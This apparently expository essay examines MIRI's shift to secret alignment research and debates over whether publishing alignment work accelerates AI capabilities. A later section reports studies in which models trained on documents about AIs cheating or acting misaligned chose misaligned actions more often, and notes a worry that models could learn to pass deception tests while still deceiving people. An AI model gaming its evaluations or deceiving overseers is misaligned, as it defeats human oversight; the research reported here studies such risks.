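MIRI found most of its candidates through its workshops for computer scientists, as it had planned. It paid all the participants' expenses, and its staff got to know possible recruits in person. It ran eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who had joined in 2018, helped through his contacts with other specialists in that kind of programming. These methods worked for MIRI, and the workshops also brought new staff to other AI safety groups. But MIRI had to spend money and staff time on them, while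 a paper can attract readers for years at almost no further cost.

A workshop also reaches only people who already know about it or know someone who does. The figures leave out people who never applied, because MIRI had no way of counting them. Examples would be a mathematician in another country who would have become interested through a paper, or a researcher who wanted an academic career later and could not go several years without publications.

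The number of hires does not show how well they suited the work. Candidates could not study the secret research in advance and decide whether they believed in it. When MIRI changed direction in 2020, some staff left because their skills particularly suited the research it was moving away from. That can happen at any research organization, but candidates able to read the work first would have had a better idea of the risk.

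## Does publishing alignment research speed up dangerous AI?

MIRI and Conjecture limited what they published because they thought some of their findings might help somebody build dangerous AI, even though this made donors warier and recruitment harder. Whether that was sensible depends on how much publishing results helps alignment research and how often the same results make AI more powerful.

### Publishing as a bet

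A result is worth publishing if

*p* × *G* > *q* × *H*

where *p* is the chance that publishing leads to a big success in alignment, *G* is the value of that success, *q* is the chance that publishing gives capabilities a big push, and *H* is the harm such a push would do.

Thomas Kwa, who worked with Soares on a partly private project, described a case that had worried his team. Suppose a team has only a small chance of a big success, perhaps because its members are inexperienced, but sharing its ideas has a 15% chance of greatly advancing AI capabilities as a side effect, whether or not the team succeeds. Kwa pointed out that such a project could easily do more harm than good on average.

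The table sets the harm of the side effect at 100 points and gives the expected result of sharing:

| Chance of success | Success worth 100 points | Success worth 300 | Success worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −14 | −12 | −5 |
| 5% | −10 | 0 | +35 |
| 10% | −5 | +15 | +85 |
| 30% | +15 | +75 | +285 |

If success would do as much good as the side effect does harm, the team needs a better than 15% chance of success. If success would do ten times as much good, the team needs a better than 1.5% chance. But Kwa also remarked that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims like these. That difference matters when success is worth 300 points, because the team should then share its ideas if its chance is 10% but keep quiet if it is 1%.

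The calculation should count only the difference that publishing makes. If a team has a 10% chance of success working in private and a 12% chance working in public, publishing adds two percentage points. With success valued at 300 points, that increase is worth 6 points, compared with an expected harm of 15. Likewise, if an AI company would have found the idea six months later anyway, the harm from publishing is that the company gets it six months sooner.

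The fixed 15% is also a pessimistic assumption, because an idea too weak to help alignment will often be too weak to help anyone. If the chance of a side effect is instead always half the chance of success, sharing is worthwhile whenever the benefit of success is more than half the harm of the side effect. The team then doesn't need to know whether its chance of success is 1% or 10%, though it still has to compare two very uncertain outcomes.

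In a rough estimate for his own team, Kwa gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking he had learned from Soares was useful for capabilities. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if its members talked to many people without publishing. The chance of it being useful and also spreading was therefore about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. He would once have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples both results. Soares replied that he thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked.

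### Leake's call to stop publishing

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Tamsin Leake, 2024) argued that nearly all research about AI is potentially an exfohazard. Far more people and money are devoted to building superintelligence than to aligning it, and Leake thought alignment was also the harder task. A finding that is equally useful for both will therefore mostly help people build unaligned systems. On this view, researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and even a small effect in the wrong direction is a reason to keep quiet.

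Leake did not accept that an idea is safe to post because it is already public. He argued that few people pay attention to every idea that would help them, so a post that reminds them of a useful one can still do harm. This argument applies Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard to almost the whole field. Leake wanted trusted researchers to share their work privately but acknowledged that no infrastructure for this existed. Until it did, he thought they should keep their ideas to themselves, and he suggested that anyone who found that too difficult could stop thinking about AI and take up a video game.

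Leake was less absolute in replies to readers, explaining that the post was meant to make people weigh whether to publish, because many did so by default. Leake also thought it was generally good to publish work on what goal an AI should have, rather than on how to make an AI pursue it, and gave decision theory, corrigibility and embedded agency as examples of work that was good to publish. One reader objected that even studying agency contributes slightly to capabilities.

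Leake had founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit working on agent foundations, a year earlier. LessWrong's *Organization Updates* dates its announcement to 19 April 2023. In the announcement, Leake promised significant caution about exfohazards, cited Conjecture's policy as a sensible precedent for sharing inside the organization, and called unlisted posts "a reasonable default" for publishing outside it. People can read an unlisted post if they have the link, but they won't find it by browsing.

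Orthogonal also published its central work openly. Leake and Persson posted the mathematics of QACI, a proposal for a formally defined goal that an AI could safely pursue, including what they believed were most of the critical details. This fits Leake's exception, since a precise description of a good goal is of little use to someone who only wants a stronger system. But the exception happens to cover the kind of research Orthogonal did, while the rule condemns most work on the systems companies actually build.

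Leake suspected that even telling the public how powerful AI is might do more harm than good, because a single strong actor who responds by building it could outweigh everyone who responds with fear. People who want governments to restrain AI can hardly avoid telling the public this, since they have to explain why restraint is necessary.

### A small field beside a large one

A commenter on Leake's post replied with a calculation that assumed at least ten people working on capabilities for every one working on safety, with both groups equally able. If every safety researcher switched to building more powerful AI, capabilities work would grow by at most 10%. If safety researchers stopped publishing, the commenter supposed, they might work half as fast. Even if not publishing removed that full 10%, they would have only 10% more time before dangerous AI arrived, so they would get about 55% as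 much done.

The commenter made up the halving for the sake of argument, but the 10% is generous to Leake's side, because safety researchers who publish advance capabilities only by accident. The calculation fails if safety researchers sometimes discover something that matters far more than expected from a group their size. The commenter doubted that this happened, but another reader offered training from human feedback as a counterexample.

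Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, doubted that accidents of this kind were common. He wrote that ideas which greatly advance capabilities are hard to find and hard to persuade anybody to use, because researchers already have more ideas than they can test and ignore most of them without strong experimental evidence or an endorsement from somebody they respect. Gao considered "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct" to be the valuable part. If he is right, a speculative forum post about a new way to train models is fairly safe, but becomes much less so if it includes a convincing experiment. MIRI's rough notes would then have been among the safer things to release.

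Gao also thought that fear of saying things could turn into fear of thinking them. Soares had used almost the same observation to justify MIRI keeping its research private. But MIRI's researchers could at least talk to one another, while the independent researchers whom Leake told to keep quiet had nobody to talk to.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues against two excuses for advancing AI: that others will soon do the same work, and that getting the most out of existing systems now avoids a nasty surprise later. It replies that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so a step that looks obvious may not be taken for years. It also argues that even small contributions to capabilities matter, because progress is exponential in its early stages and a small advance now would bring catastrophe significantly closer.

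Exponential growth alone does not make an early finding speed up AI more than a late one. If capabilities double every year and a finding improves them by 5%, every later milestone arrives about 26 days earlier, whether the finding comes in 2018 or 2026. An early finding would have a larger effect if it attracted investors who then paid for faster progress.

In a reply to Conjecture, Paul Christiano estimated that the harm from safety work's side effects on AI capabilities was roughly 1% to 10% of the work's value, with his personal estimate close to 1%. He argued that avoiding 30% of safety topics because of such worries would reduce the field's output by more than 30%, since the remaining researchers would crowd into fewer topics. These were guesses, but Conjecture had offered no competing figures.

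Both sides argue from the likelihood that somebody else will find an idea anyway. Those who want to publish say that their paper therefore does little harm. One alignment researcher drew the opposite conclusion in a forum discussion. He argued that if an idea is true and important for AGI, other people will have to discover it before they can build AGI, so he could keep it to himself and return to it once they had. Waiting does little harm if the safety work that depends on the idea is quick, but if that work takes years, he will have missed time he could have spent on it.

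### Logical induction and human feedback

Logical induction, which MIRI had worried about releasing, seems to have had no significant use in machine learning. The method was never practical, so its lack of use is weak evidence about more applicable work. It also does not rule out Soares's fear that alignment theory will turn out like probability theory.

Training from human feedback is a much harder case. People rate a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that get high ratings. Christiano began developing the method at OpenAI in 2017 as a first step toward aligning more powerful systems, and his team published its initial results. Colleagues later applied it to language models, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI.

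In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails. He also thought that copying good human examples worked nearly as well commercially, so companies would have managed without RLHF for a while and then invented it. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

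Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He saw human feedback as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. He said he had been arguing for two years that the method would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that defenders of the research had told him it would not.

Christiano answered that human feedback had made only a modest difference when people compared otherwise similar models. He credited ChatGPT's success to a conversational design, easy access and a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought somebody would have closed that gap soon, probably by the release of GPT-4. He also objected to Habryka's way of assigning credit. Applying it to the invention of transformers, Microsoft's investment, Google's hesitation and every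 other important cause would account for far more investment than there had been.

ChatGPT probably mattered more than "a few days" suggests. But Christiano's footnote covered only his own contribution up to 2020, while Habryka was estimating the effect of a product released two years later. They disagree mostly about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Christiano also thought slowing progress early delays dangerous AI by less than people hope, because companies catch up quickly once they realize what is possible. In his example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much for safety research as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel out. He still thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3.

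OpenAI developed the method in-house, so it could still have built ChatGPT if Christiano's team had never shared the method outside the company. According to Habryka, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own version before ChatGPT appeared, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. The papers had been public for years by then. So this case is better evidence against doing useful alignment research inside a company that sells AI than against publishing it. Once ChatGPT had shown that the method could make money, the papers presumably did help rivals copy it.

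### Interpretability and new model designs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network has learned, piece by piece. A researcher who understands those computations might be able to tell when a model is deceiving people, or might see how to build a better model. Marius Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, described three ways the work could help capabilities:

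- It could lead directly to a better model. Hobbhahn and his co-author, Lawrence Chan, knew of no case where making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable.
- It could suggest an idea that somebody else develops. They knew of two cases.
- It could give developers better tools for checking a model while they improve it.

Both cases of borrowing involved Anthropic's research on induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. The designers of two new architectures, H3 and Hyena, cited this research as a central motivation and confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan. They wanted to replace attention, the mechanism that lets a standard model compare every word in a text with every other. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length,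 while H3's grows only slightly faster than the length itself. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, attention takes 100 times as much computation and H3 about 13 times as much.

Chan later said that the worry about H3 was one reason he and Hobbhahn wrote their analysis. He did not think H3 should change anyone's mind much because, as far as he knew, no advance whose designers credited interpretability had improved the best models. His argument is weaker now, because the designers of Mamba, an architecture from late 2023, built on H3, and Nvidia and other companies have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. This does not show that Anthropic sped anything up by publishing. Work on this family of models had begun before H3, and H3's designers might have found the same weakness without reading about induction heads.

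Interpretability researchers have their own reasons to claim that their work has practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defense of the field, credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Much of that study was informal and had nothing to do with alignment, but the example suggests that understanding models helps people improve them, as those who favor secrecy have argued.

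Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability had contributed so little to capabilities by 2023 partly because it was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. They expected its value for capabilities to grow roughly in proportion to its value for alignment. Lucius, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected anyone who understood models that well to be able to improve them enormously. On this view, the lack of harm so far would not be reassuring, because interpretability would become dangerous only as it began to succeed.

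They also warned that a few findings have most of the impact. A team that publishes five minor results without harm has learned almost nothing about what would happen if it published a major one. The benefits are also concentrated in a few findings, so a team that withholds whatever looks important could lose most of the benefits of publishing.

Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to choose their audience according to the result. They said a basic insight into how networks work should go first to a few trusted people, while another example of a known kind of circuit can be shared anywhere. They thought beginners should not worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to be dangerous. Cautious researchers have a reason to prefer forums to machine learning conferences, because a higher proportion of forum readers care about alignment, but this no longer holds if a post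 goes viral.

Among the people they consulted, Soares said that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community that shared research freely among its members but with nobody else. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy and wanted a large field with many academics. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard and thought the choice of project mattered more than the choice to publish, because research that would do harm if published is mostly not worth doing. By that reasoning, MIRI's most valuable ideas might not have been worth pursuing, since its researchers thought those ideas might also be the most dangerous.

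A reader of the analysis pointed out that interpretability consists largely of tools, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The reader would accept AI capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Secrecy would do much less harm if the field needed one brilliant insight, which a small group might find alone.

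### Comparisons with computer security

Other fields have dealt with dangerous findings for longer. Nonlinear, a charity incubator, summarized advice from several of them, much of it from people who worry about engineered diseases. One suggestion is to ask how large an effect the information could have, and then how many people already know it or soon will. When a powerful idea is already widespread, controlling what people do with it makes more sense than suppressing it. By this test, human feedback was a poor candidate for secrecy if Christiano was right that others would soon have invented it.

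In computer security, someone who discovers a flaw in a program is expected to tell its maker privately and go public once there is a fix. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, and users who install the fix are safer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but warned against assuming the same about AI research. The balance depends on how much the information adds to what attackers would learn on their own, and on whether defenders can use it to protect themselves.

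Some alignment research resembles a report of a software flaw. If researchers discover that a model deceives its users under certain conditions, a short period of private warning makes sense because the developer can retrain the model before the finding is published. No patch can undo an insight that makes every future model cheaper to train, and delaying its publication does little good unless the field uses the time to solve the alignment problem. MIRI was worried about insights of this kind, and the computer security rule of allowing time for a fix before publication does not establish when to release them.

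### Models that read about misalignment

Alignment research might also do harm through AI systems trained on it. Companies train language models on web text, which includes forum posts about AIs that deceive people and seize power. A model trained to predict such text may learn that AI assistants behave this way. The researcher Alex Turner called the result self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. This can happen even if no company adopts the ideas in the research, and forum posts are as risky as papers.

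Early in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents that discussed AI systems cheating on their training objectives but contained no examples of it. The model then cheated more, although further standard training removed the worst of the behavior.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*, training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced roughly 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents. One model's invented documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

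The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents covered the same situations as the questions based on articles. The questions based on textbooks had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether the lesson spread. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
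|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly helped, but the filter caught novels, news and film plots as well as alignment research, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from researchers' own writing. Adding a lot of text about misaligned AI made no difference on the textbook questions, which is reassuring for anyone deciding whether to write another post on the subject.

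The models were then trained to be assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the model originally trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra documents about aligned AI. Oddly, the model given extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

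Answering a multiple-choice question is very different from working independently. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model about the size of its o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model. After the model's main training, OpenAI gave one copy 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, a second copy 230,000 documents about misaligned AI, and a third copy neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the differences.

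On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the two models trained on extra documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. On tests where the models acted as agents, such as programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, all three had similar average scores. On some tests, training on documents about misaligned AI improved behavior.

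OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues had used, and added them late in training. The effect might be stronger if a model were trained on such text from the start, as models are with real forum posts. For now, the evidence of harm comes mainly from tests that closely resemble the training documents.

If the hazard is serious, AI companies can deal with it more easily than researchers can. An alignment researcher who doesn't publish keeps only a few pages out of training data that still contains decades of science fiction. A company can filter its training data or add text about AIs that behave well. Tice and colleagues found that adding such text worked much better, and that it lowered average scores on common capability tests by at most four percentage points.

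Filtering matters more for another risk Hobbhahn and Chan raised, that future models may read how researchers test them for deception and learn to pass the tests. Developers might also train models directly against any published test, so that the models pass it but still deceive people in ways nobody thought to check. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended keeping some tests in reserve, which a group can do while still publishing its methods and findings.

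## Did closed research go faster or better?

When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences. Such data could test Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up MIRI's research significantly, even after accounting for all the drawbacks. Eight years later, outsiders can judge that prediction only from a few paragraphs in MIRI's annual reports and the recollections of some people who worked there.

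### What MIRI was trying to build

MIRI's *2018 Update* gave three aims for the research the organization had begun the year before: "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", looking for parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", and experimenting with specific alignment problems.

Optimization here means searching for a good answer. In a neural network, gradient descent does the searching, and nobody can easily tell from the finished network how it reaches its answers. MIRI wanted an alternative built from parts whose role in the reasoning was clear from the start.

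MIRI's choice of tools fits this goal. In 2019 it reported that its work in Haskell benefited from experience with dependent types. An ordinary type can tell the computer to expect a list of numbers, while a dependent type can specify a list of exactly five, so that the computer rejects any program that might supply four. This lets programmers prove facts about a program as they write it, instead of testing it afterward. Edward Kmett, MIRI's Haskell specialist, was trying to create programming languages that were both fast and suited to such strong guarantees. Soares considered this very ambitious.

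Outsiders do not know how these pieces fitted together. MIRI does not seem to have published a program, theorem or experiment from the core of the project, so outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI had a partial design for an AI or mainly a set of better concepts.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019 Soares reported steady progress, though less than he had expected. He and his colleagues would study a difficulty for hours, realize that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. For example, he said that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, might be the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He warned that years can pass between sizable results in such research, but he thought the team was on a productive track and would have results it was more excited about "before too long".

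A year later MIRI announced that it was changing course. Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some of the staff who stayed tried to rescue it, and others moved on to different experiments. Soares still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue it left the institute less time to look for a better plan.

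Soares listed poor execution, the difficulty of the subject and a flawed theory as possible causes. He did not mention secrecy, though it could have contributed to poor execution, because a team that hears little criticism may carry out a good plan badly. He said that MIRI had lost hope partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

MIRI's failure is some evidence against Soares's forecast but does not refute it. He had predicted that MIRI would work faster in private than in public, and in 2020 he said it was not working fast enough. If the research would have taken 20 years in the open and secrecy made it 50% faster, it would still have taken a little over 13 years, and it might have looked just as hopeless after three. Soares had not said how anyone could measure the speed-up, and MIRI did not return to the forecast when it reported the failure.

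The 2019 report suggests a weakness in how MIRI judged its progress. Soares relied heavily on the feeling of becoming less confused each week, and a researcher can become steadily less confused about a framework that turns out to be useless. Outside readers can be wrong too, but if they use a result or find a flaw in it, the researcher gets evidence that does not depend on this feeling.

In 2020, because of the pandemic, many MIRI researchers moved to quieter, more rural places, where they lived and worked together. They found the benefits surprisingly large. Research felt faster, they ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most for their decisions, and they changed direction more often. MIRI described dropping its 2017 research directions as the biggest of these changes. The move helped the researchers find out sooner whether their work was succeeding, while they still kept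 it secret.

In the same report, MIRI said that small research retreats often lead to unusually productive conversations. Much of their energy presumably comes from being new and short, it said, though it suspected there were other reasons too. Soares had used reports from MIRI's closed retreats as evidence for secrecy in 2018, and this explanation weakens that evidence.

### Public work at the same institute

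Some MIRI researchers kept publishing while the secret program was running. The institute named two projects as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of modeling agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities being considered. Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

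MIRI's open researchers produced work that others could read and build on, while the secret program ended with nothing its leaders wanted to continue as their main effort. But the comparison is unfair because the secret program was much more ambitious. MIRI also warned that its public work was not representative of the rest, and most of its smaller research programs were secret too.

Some researchers also chose work that they didn't need to keep secret. One who received MIRI funding said the policy had no direct effect on their work because they would drop an idea that seemed likely to increase risk rather than pursue it in secret. Kmett wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work in private because he needed a lot more outside feedback. He said Soares had given him a lot of latitude in choosing what to work on. If others made similar choices, the projects that most needed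 outside readers stayed open, and secrecy did less damage than if MIRI had applied it to everyone.

In practice the rule was also looser than the announcement suggested. Soares wrote in 2019 that if everyone on a research program thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without a lot of bureaucracy. He wanted the default to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, without putting extra procedures in the way of the others.

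Jessica Taylor, who helped prove the logical induction result and left MIRI in 2017, thought its research had got worse. In the comments under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* (2021), a LessWrong discussion of one of her posts, she said MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017 and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She added that she might be exaggerating the change because she had become disillusioned. Another commenter agreed that something important had been lost around 2017.

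The policy would have reduced publications even if the research had improved, so the drop is poor evidence of a decline. Taylor also had little opportunity to see the private work. But at least one MIRI employee, Duncan Sabien, thought highly of the older, more open program. Giving a personal opinion, he called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

### "Don't ask what your colleagues are doing"

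Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015, so she saw the secrecy that came before the 2018 announcement. She described it in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021); CFAR is a related nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. She wrote that many of her colleagues had secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, whom she later identified as Soares, who could connect people with similar projects.

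Soares remembered it differently. He said various researchers wanted to do some closed research, and the staff then argued at length about what a project lead could keep private, such as the results, the direction of the research or even the names of the people involved. He recalled telling them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they would stop circling these questions "like moths to a flame" and get back to work. Taylor replied that the idea might have come from other researchers, but she remembered hearing the rule at a meeting as an instruction from above. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterward.

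Whichever memory is more accurate, secrecy also hindered research in Soares's version. He says he stepped in because the staff were spending research time deciding what they could tell one another.

Several readers thought Taylor was describing normal practice. People who do classified government work share information only with colleagues who need it, and sometimes they cannot admit that a project exists. These rules are meant to limit the damage when somebody makes a mistake, as even trustworthy people do. Another reader suggested that an organization has to adopt such rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterward may be too late. Yudkowsky had recommended the same need-to-know rule for AGI projects.

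Taylor answered that this rule protected very little. It hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could infer a new AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without describing it. Conjecture chose this arrangement in 2022.

Sharing information only with those who need it also works best when somebody knows who needs it. A manager whose engineers are building a machine to a known design can divide up the work and tell each group what it needs to know. MIRI, however, was still trying to find out which concepts it needed. If three researchers had been working separately on the three problems in Soares's order theory example and could not discuss their work, only an executive who understood all three problems in detail could have noticed that they needed the same mathematics. One critic of MIRI's secrecy argued that it slowed information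 down most among MIRI's own staff and allies, and so would usually hurt them more than it hurt their adversaries.

Taylor returned to the subject in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), writing that MIRI had seemed to her to put secrecy ahead of doing research at a decent pace. She thought this was a losing strategy because developers who cared less about safety would keep moving. She also complained that staff and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was secret too.

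She pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it. Mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries kept their methods secret and used them to win public contests. She said MIRI's leaders had offered no comparable proof. A commenter replied that if they did know how to build an AGI, they would have every reason to keep quiet about it. That is a fair reason to withhold a dangerous result, but it would not have stopped MIRI from demonstrating its progress on a harmless one.

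Taylor also said that being unable to talk about what worried her had contributed to serious mental health problems, though others disputed her account of the causes. The same commenter thought she often presented inferences as facts. Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

### A small team under Soares, 2022 to 2023

The fullest description of secret research at MIRI is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong about a later and much smaller project. In it, Kwa looked back on a year of work with Soares. Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett began in September 2022, and three others joined over the following months. Most of the team had less than two years of research experience.

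Soares met the team during one week in every six, for about four hours a day. If they met on five days of that week, he averaged more than three hours a week with them, which is plenty for an adviser. But the team could spend five weeks on an idea before finding out that he thought it was a mistake. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be more taxing for him.

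They first tried to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the possibility that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not. Later they worked on a more general theory of how an idealized goal-directed system thinks. They usually worked on a problem for a few days to a few months, then abandoned it because they concluded that it was intractable or not really what they wanted. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what they produced.

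Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were close to insights that would make AI more capable. Kwa understood him to believe that good researchers could manage without them, and that this team was too unlikely to succeed for the benefit of sharing them to outweigh the risk. The ideas Soares did share were to stay inside a single "info bubble" for the whole project unless he approved their release. Team members could decide whether to share their own ideas.

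The members had trouble telling whose ideas were whose. They had joined to learn how Soares thought, so almost anything they came up with might owe something to him. Before talking to an outsider, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which earlier ones. Kwa said this "really disincentivized us from sharing anything". He also thought they spent far too much time discussing how to estimate the danger of Soares's way of thinking.

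The team therefore heard outside criticism late. When they talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team did not think differently enough from other computer scientists to expect a lot of easy discoveries. Kwa gave the episode as an example of the harm done by too much caution. He had already cut his hours to a quarter in March 2023 because the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on, so an earlier conversation might have saved him about six months.

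Soares later commented on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that the team had misunderstood its own rules. He said he had agreed with Hebbar that the members would owe their confidentiality to Hebbar and his judgment, not to Soares, and that he had tried to explain this to everyone, perhaps without success. Kwa then corrected his account, saying that Soares had insisted on secrecy in only a couple of cases and that the team had otherwise preferred to ask him. Some of the caution was therefore stricter than anyone had demanded. A confidentiality rule can easily suppress more than its author intended, because people who are unsure what they may say tend to say nothing.

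Kwa thought a similar project should start in the open and become private once it produced impressive results, because a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. A reader objected that the early work could already contain the dangerous information. Kwa replied that people in machine learning don't work out everything that follows from what is public, so it matters most to hold back the first impressive paper.

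His teammate Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, disagreed with much of this. He said in the same dialogue that the secrecy requirements seemed basically reasonable and that he had learned more in the past six months than in any other period of his life. He accepted that the project had failed if the standard was solving any part of alignment. But he attributed much of the delay to poor communication between Soares and the team, which he guessed had slowed them down by a factor of two.

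Gillen and Kwa were partly describing different periods. Barnett, who placed himself between them, said that the project changed around June 2023, when the team understood what Soares wanted and began learning research methods from him. Before that, they had often lost months on work that Soares did not find promising. Barnett was disappointed with the results, but he thought he had gained a picture of the alignment problem that nobody could get from MIRI's public writing alone.

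Soares said he had only skimmed the dialogue, but he thought it left out how the project began. Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. Soares was happy to pay them but reluctant to give them much of his time, and they settled for his occasional attention. He thought this explained many choices that otherwise looked like avoidable mistakes.

If Soares would not have worked with the team in the open, the project should be compared with a group of beginners working without him. Kwa was sure they would have had worse prospects on their own, because nothing would have set them apart from other junior researchers.

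### Was secrecy to blame?

Nobody ran the same projects in public with similar people for comparison. MIRI's 2017 program was meant to find a new foundation for AI, and its leaders gave up after about three years. Researchers working in the open have not found one either, since the leading companies still train neural networks by gradient descent. A small institute would probably have failed at this even if it had published its work.

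In 2020 MIRI wrote that its disappointment with its own research had not made it less pessimistic about the alternatives, even though much of the rest of the field published freely. By MIRI's standard, open and closed research were both failing, so its own failure cannot show which is worse. Someone with a higher opinion of open research will see more of a contrast. When Kwa left, he was most excited about interpretability and AI control (using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned), and he saw an "explosion of really good work" in both. But researchers in those areas could test their ideas on existing models, which probably helped them at least as much as openness did.

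The people who complained about secrecy did not claim that it alone had ruined the research. Kwa mostly blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Kwa thought, but was not sure, that the project would have been more likely to succeed if the team had known all of Soares's ideas. He and Taylor said that secrecy delayed criticism, kept guidance from researchers, made them spend time working out what they could say, and left them unaware of what their colleagues were doing. Kwa had also heard former MIRI employees complain about having to build part of a project without knowing what it was for, though this had not happened to him. Another participant in the discussion had heard that MIRI's rules were "fairly paralyzing for some people".

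Most of these costs were not among those Soares listed in 2018, which mainly concerned MIRI's dealings with outsiders. Researchers inside MIRI were supposed to gain freedom, but Taylor and Kwa could not talk freely there. The argument for closed research depends on everyone inside being able to share everything with each other, which siloing prevents. Their accounts are therefore evidence against the forecast, at least for the people who had to work under such rules.

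Taylor's and Kwa's accounts are less informative about the main program. Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, and Kwa arrived almost two years after the program had failed. The engineers and mathematicians who worked on it in between have said little in public about how secrecy affected them. Some may have enjoyed the freedom that Soares promised.

### MIRI's turn to policy

After 2020 MIRI's leaders became gloomier about technical research in general. In late 2021, when the institute announced a project that would pay for creative writing, Soares wrote that he knew of no plan with much hope of bringing about a very good future. By then MIRI was also talking more in public and published long debates between its researchers and people who disagreed with them.

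The larger change, from research toward policy, began in 2023. In March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down the development of advanced AI. In October, Malo Bourgon took over from Soares as head of MIRI. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. It aimed to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team the same year.

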